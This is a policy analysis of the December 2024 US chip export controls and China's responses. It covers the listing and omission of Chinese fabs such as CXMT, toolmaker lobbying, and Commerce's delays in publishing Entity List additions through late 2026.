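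Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent to 2.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and it lost 623 million yuan after a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier. The fight over Nexperia, which Yicai Global blames, can explain only part of the fall in revenue. At the rate of the third quarter of 2025, chips would have brought in about 13 billion of Wingtech's 29.8 billion yuan in revenue for the first nine months of that year. Most of the rest came from the assembly business, which it has since sold. More than half of the lost revenue is therefore due to that sale and, to the extent that the listing forced the sale, to BIS's decision of December 2024.

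### China's direct answer to the December package

China first responded on 3 December 2024, the day after the US rules. Its commerce ministry announced that it would in principle stop permitting exports to the US of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. It also ordered stricter checks on who was buying graphite and why. Gallium is used in radio chips and LEDs, germanium in infrared lenses, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. Superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, are used in cutting and polishing tools. China already required export licences for the three elements, but now it would in principle refuse those licences for exports to the US.

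The ministry formally cited national security and non-proliferation. But its spokesperson accused Washington the same day of abusing export controls, and that statement and the timing make this a well-documented case of retaliation. China's aim is less clear. It may have wanted to hurt American chip and defence companies, deter further listings, or have something to trade away later.

The evidence that China retaliated by targeting Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, is more circumstantial. On 9 December 2024 China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into the company. The regulator cited possible breaches of the conditions it had set for approving Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking firm. It did not mention the US rules, so the case for retaliation rests on the date and the choice of target.

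The regulator may also have had a real complaint. Its conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers, and US controls had since stopped the company from selling them its best chips. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Two months later the White House said that China would end its antitrust investigations of US chip companies as part of the trade truce. This makes it more likely that Beijing was using the inquiry as leverage, whatever its legal merits.

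China suspended the mineral restrictions in November 2025, the same month that the US suspended the Affiliates Rule. Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but each government extended its own by about two months. The US suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China's runs to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The matching timetables suggest that each government is waiting to see what the other does, although the US notice does not mention the minerals and Xinhua's report does not mention the US rule.

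China suspended most of its direct response to the December 2024 package but kept a ban on dual-use exports to the US military. The United States left the 140 companies on the list, though it has made no new listings since October 2025, and instead suspended the Affiliates Rule, which it had issued nine months after the package. If neither government renews its suspension, the Affiliates Rule will return about two and a half weeks before China's ban on mineral exports.

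## The chip factories listed and left off

By December 2024 nearly every prominent Chinese toolmaker was on the Entity List, with AMEC the main exception. BIS was more selective about the fabs that buy chipmaking machines, adding a few with ties to Huawei and leaving out some of the largest buyers in China.

| Company | Main products | Position after 2 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SwaySure | DRAM | Added, with Footnote 5 |
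| Pengxinxu | Logic chips | Added, with Footnote 5 |
| Qingdao Si'En | Chips | Added, with Footnote 5 |
| Wuhan Xinxin | Memory, including planned HBM | Added, with Footnote 5 and a special licence exception |
| CXMT | DRAM, including planned HBM | Not on the list |
| SMIC's newer fabs | Logic chips, officially of older types | Not on the list |
| Shenzhen Pengjin | Chipmaking equipment | Considered, but not added |

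### The fabs that BIS added

SwaySure and Pengxinxu are in Shenzhen, where Huawei has been trying to build a complete supply chain for advanced chips. They and Qingdao Si'En are among the companies that BIS said posed a risk of helping Huawei. Rhodium Group thought that Footnote 5, which extends US export controls to foreign-made machines, would immediately make any company designated under it a liability for multinational suppliers.

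Wuhan Xinxin got gentler treatment. Its parent is YMTC, China's top maker of flash memory, which the US put on the list in December 2022. Industry sources told CSIS that YMTC's network kept buying most of the US equipment it wanted through shell companies, and CSIS considered Xinxin arguably the most important of them. Xinxin is also reportedly Huawei's main partner for making high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

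BIS put Xinxin on the list but made it eligible for a new licence exception called Restricted Fabrication Facility. Under this exception, suppliers can ship some of the simpler chipmaking tools without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover equipment in categories 3B993 and 3B994, or any tool that the supplier knows will help make advanced chips.

CSIS feared that Xinxin would buy machines by claiming they were for older chips and later use them to make HBM. The excluded categories limit that risk, though a buyer willing to deceive its suppliers could still get around them. CSIS acknowledged that the new terms were stricter than before, when Xinxin was not on the list. It also worried about the precedent, because equipment companies could now ask for the same exception for every fab BIS proposed to list.

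### CXMT and the other omissions

The most conspicuous omission was the DRAM maker CXMT, a likely domestic source of the HBM that Washington had just stopped Huawei from buying abroad. CXMT's output grew from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, and the company was aiming for 300,000. These figures are rough because CSIS took them from a news site that cited DIGITIMES.

Growth on that scale requires a lot of machines. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said on the day the rules were released that CXMT bought more equipment than any other company in China and was the biggest Chinese customer of the American toolmaker Applied Materials. He was speaking to the podcast host Jordan Schneider in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*.

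Rhodium mentioned rumours that CXMT was already making HBM2 in volume, while Patel thought its HBM subsidiary was about a year from production. Even if CXMT was making HBM2, it was still behind, because Huawei was using the next version, HBM2E, which no Chinese company could yet make. CXMT had reportedly begun buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, ten months before the new controls.

Patel also accused CXMT of evading the old 18-nanometre limit for DRAM by relabelling a 17-nanometre process as 18.5. The new tests of cell area and density make it harder to evade the controls this way.

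SMIC has been on the list since 2020, but several of its fabs are newer. Analysts told the Washington Post, in a report carried by Stars and Stripes, that these fabs could still receive any US technology that other rules did not ban. Patel said the newer fabs claimed to make only chips of 28 nanometres and above, which his fellow guest, Gregory Allen of CSIS, doubted.

Some fabs are also physically connected to a neighbour by a wafer bridge, so a machine in an unlisted building can process wafers for a listed one. The December rules list such a link to an advanced fab as a warning sign for exporters. The suspended Affiliates Rule would go further and cover every fab that is at least half owned by SMIC.

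Patel estimated that the list also left out more than half of Huawei's chip plants. He quoted the Financial Times, which had asked a US official how many there were. The official would say only that the controls focused on advanced chip production. Another person told the newspaper that some Huawei plants were not yet running, so nobody could be sure what they would make.

Shenzhen Pengjin, which makes chipmaking equipment, was also left off the list. The Biden administration had considered adding it and CXMT but decided not to, according to the Bloomberg report *U.S. tightens curbs on China’s access to AI memory, chip tools* (Hawkins, 2024).

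### The evidence on lobbying

Three American toolmakers, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, lobbied the US government over the package. Hawkins reported that sanctions on Huawei's suppliers were a key focus of their campaign. For months the companies argued that restrictions on Chinese fabs would hurt American industry unless allied governments adopted similar ones. This does not show that the lobbying succeeded.

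Their argument had some merit because Japanese and Dutch companies shipping from home were exempt. If Washington had listed CXMT and Tokyo had allowed sales to continue, Japanese toolmakers could have taken many of the orders that Applied Materials lost. Schneider countered that the US did not need its allies' consent. It could have removed the exemption and threatened foreign toolmakers with huge fines, because they could not easily design American technology out of their machines. According to Hawkins, Biden officials floated applying US controls to Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML but decided against it.

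The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials and analysts, reported that the administration had considered listing some fabs but left them off after pressure from allies and American industry. It named CXMT as one of the excluded fabs. It did not say whether the allies or the companies had more influence, or which of them had kept each fab off the list.

The toolmakers seem to have lost their lobbying effort over Huawei's fabs. Two US officials told the Post that the companies had sought looser controls on those fabs and that Commerce had been sympathetic. The White House and the State, Defense and Energy departments resisted, and the proposal failed. The same companies could still have succeeded over CXMT. But if the other departments could overrule Commerce on Huawei, sympathy at Commerce was probably not enough to protect CXMT.

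A third official told the Post that industry lobbying "was not part of the interagency calculus." That denial covers only deliberations between departments. Commerce could have taken the companies' concerns into account beforehand, without the other departments ever discussing them. Government sources told CSIS that Commerce and BIS tend to be more receptive to exporters than other agencies are.

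CSIS also described a less public way for companies to influence the controls. BIS issues advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how the rules apply to a particular case. It generally writes them without consulting other departments and rarely publishes them. In a single letter, BIS can in effect decide that a given fab does not make advanced chips. Industry sources said these letters had greatly expanded legal sales of equipment to China in recent years.

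Allen's CSIS analysis explains CXMT's absence from the list by saying that the equipment industry found the company's orders too attractive to give up. He inferred this from the size of CXMT's expansion, which gives the industry a motive but doesn't show that the industry changed the decision.

The evidence about Japan is weaker still. DIGITIMES, citing sources in China's chip supply chain, reported that the Japanese government had argued forcefully against listing CXMT. CSIS called the report unconfirmed and speculated that Tokyo may have told Washington that Japan would keep approving sales to CXMT whatever the US did. If so, American toolmakers would have lost a major customer through a listing that kept rather few machines from CXMT, and US officials could have rejected it for that reason without any lobbying.

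### Was the list too narrow?

Allen found the treatment of CXMT "baffling". He said the US was telling China that it could no longer buy foreign HBM while exempting the company most likely to make HBM in China. A ban on imports gives a domestic producer a captive market, and may even help the producer if it can still buy foreign machines.

CXMT cannot buy machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, but Allen thought this would hold back a memory maker less than a maker of logic chips. Micron did not plan to start using them until 2025 and was still competitive. Allen also argued that CXMT's purchases for ordinary DRAM mattered, because large-scale production gives its engineers experience they can later apply to HBM, and every foreign machine it buys is one fewer that Chinese toolmakers have to learn to build.

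He argued more broadly in the Washington Post that the worst choice was to announce an intention to cut China off and then leave so many loopholes that the US bore nearly all of the policy's downsides for a fraction of the benefit. He could see a case for selling China everything and a case for selling it very little.

Patel's criticism was that if officials wait for a fab to produce advanced chips before listing it, most of its equipment will already be installed. A company building a fab buys and installs the machines before it produces any chips. He gave the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which was expected to spend 2025 buying tools for 2-nanometre chips that would reach customers in 2026.

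Allen thought BIS was behaving like a police force that treats suspects as innocent until proven guilty. He preferred the approach of counterintelligence agencies, which can withdraw a suspected spy's security clearance without proof. The law would have allowed this, since BIS had listed Wuhan Xinxin in the same rule only because it might become involved in advanced-node chips.

But if BIS lists fabs early, some will turn out to make ordinary chips, and American companies will have lost sales unnecessarily. CSIS itself describes limiting the damage to US industry as one of the three aims of the controls. How early BIS should act therefore depends partly on how many harmless fabs it is willing to list, and neither critic gave a number.

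At a press briefing, a reporter asked how many Huawei-linked entities the government knew about but was not listing. A senior official replied that the rules focused on Chinese firms trying to develop advanced chip capabilities, not on ties to any one company, according to Hawkins. This doesn't fit the list very well, because BIS cited the risk of helping Huawei as its ground for ten of the 140 additions, and CXMT was left off although it was trying to develop advanced memory.

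The country-wide equipment controls apply to CXMT even though it was left off the list. The December rules extended those controls to tools used to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as machines that etch very deep, narrow holes. The older limits on knowingly supplying advanced chip production also still apply. Rhodium said BIS was betting that the equipment rule would be enough to limit CXMT's access to the foreign machines it needed for HBM.

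Because CXMT was left off the list, it mainly kept its access to general-purpose machines and parts for less advanced memory. This access could be valuable if the same machines can also help make HBM. No new control could take back the equipment CXMT had been buying since February 2024.

A listing might not have stopped CXMT's expansion either. Fujian Jinhua, a smaller DRAM maker, was already under US sanctions and still raised its production, according to the same DIGITIMES report that gave CXMT's output.

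Rhodium judged the package stronger than press reports had suggested. It saw the controls on foreign-made goods and the listings aimed at Huawei and SMIC as a powerful combination. It too said CXMT's absence raised "legitimate questions", and named the company as a candidate for a later listing. Its judgement also depended on allied governments tightening their own controls. McGuire's testimony suggests that they had not done enough, at least on components.

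The critics saw some value in the rules. Allen called them "undeniably stronger" than the previous year's update, and Schneider gave them a C+. Allen, Schneider and Rhodium agreed that BIS had tightened the controls and that leaving out CXMT was hard to explain. They differed mainly on how much the omissions weakened the rest of the controls.

### The listings that Commerce has not published

The committee that decides on listings voted in 2025 to add CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (June 2026). They said Commerce had not published the additions. One source said at least 75 of the approved companies were Chinese firms working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

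Commerce publishes the list, so it can keep a company off by delaying publication, even after the other departments have won a majority vote. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly described the same problem in November 2026, in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips. "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," he said, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

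Reuters' sources attributed the delay to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, who they said had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay. President Trump later came close to confirming the sources' explanation, saying in November 2026 that his commerce secretary was being careful not to upset China.

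The 2025 vote strengthens the case that CXMT belonged on the list, but it doesn't explain why the Biden administration left it off. The committee voted under a new president and may have had new evidence. The reasons for leaving CXMT off may also have changed, since accounts from 2024 mention industry and allies, while those from 2026 mention the trade truce with China.

BIS made additions to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but made none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, according to Koren and Spicher's (2026) CSIS analysis, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*. They warned that a list that stops growing loses value because buyers keep switching to new intermediaries.

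That pause is now over. On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies, citing the risk that they would divert advanced computing goods to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) names all seven, which are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips. The additions came after a scandal at Nvidia led members of Congress to demand action on Megaspeed, so they are weak evidence that Commerce has begun working through the backlog of Chinese names.

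CXMT was not among the seven and was apparently still off the Entity List in early December 2026. Seyfferth (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*, that Senator Tom Cotton wanted to bar the company from the US market. CXMT is on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, which does not itself impose export licensing. The Pentagon added it in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). CXMT is suing to be removed.

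CXMT had about 1 percent of the world DRAM market in 2023, according to CSIS. *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was the world's fourth-largest producer and was trying to use a global memory shortage to expand abroad. Three companies dominate the market, so the fourth-largest producer may still have a fairly small share.

Congress may restrict companies like CXMT before Commerce does. In late November 2026, several bills to limit China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment were on course to be included in the annual defence bill, which could pass within weeks.
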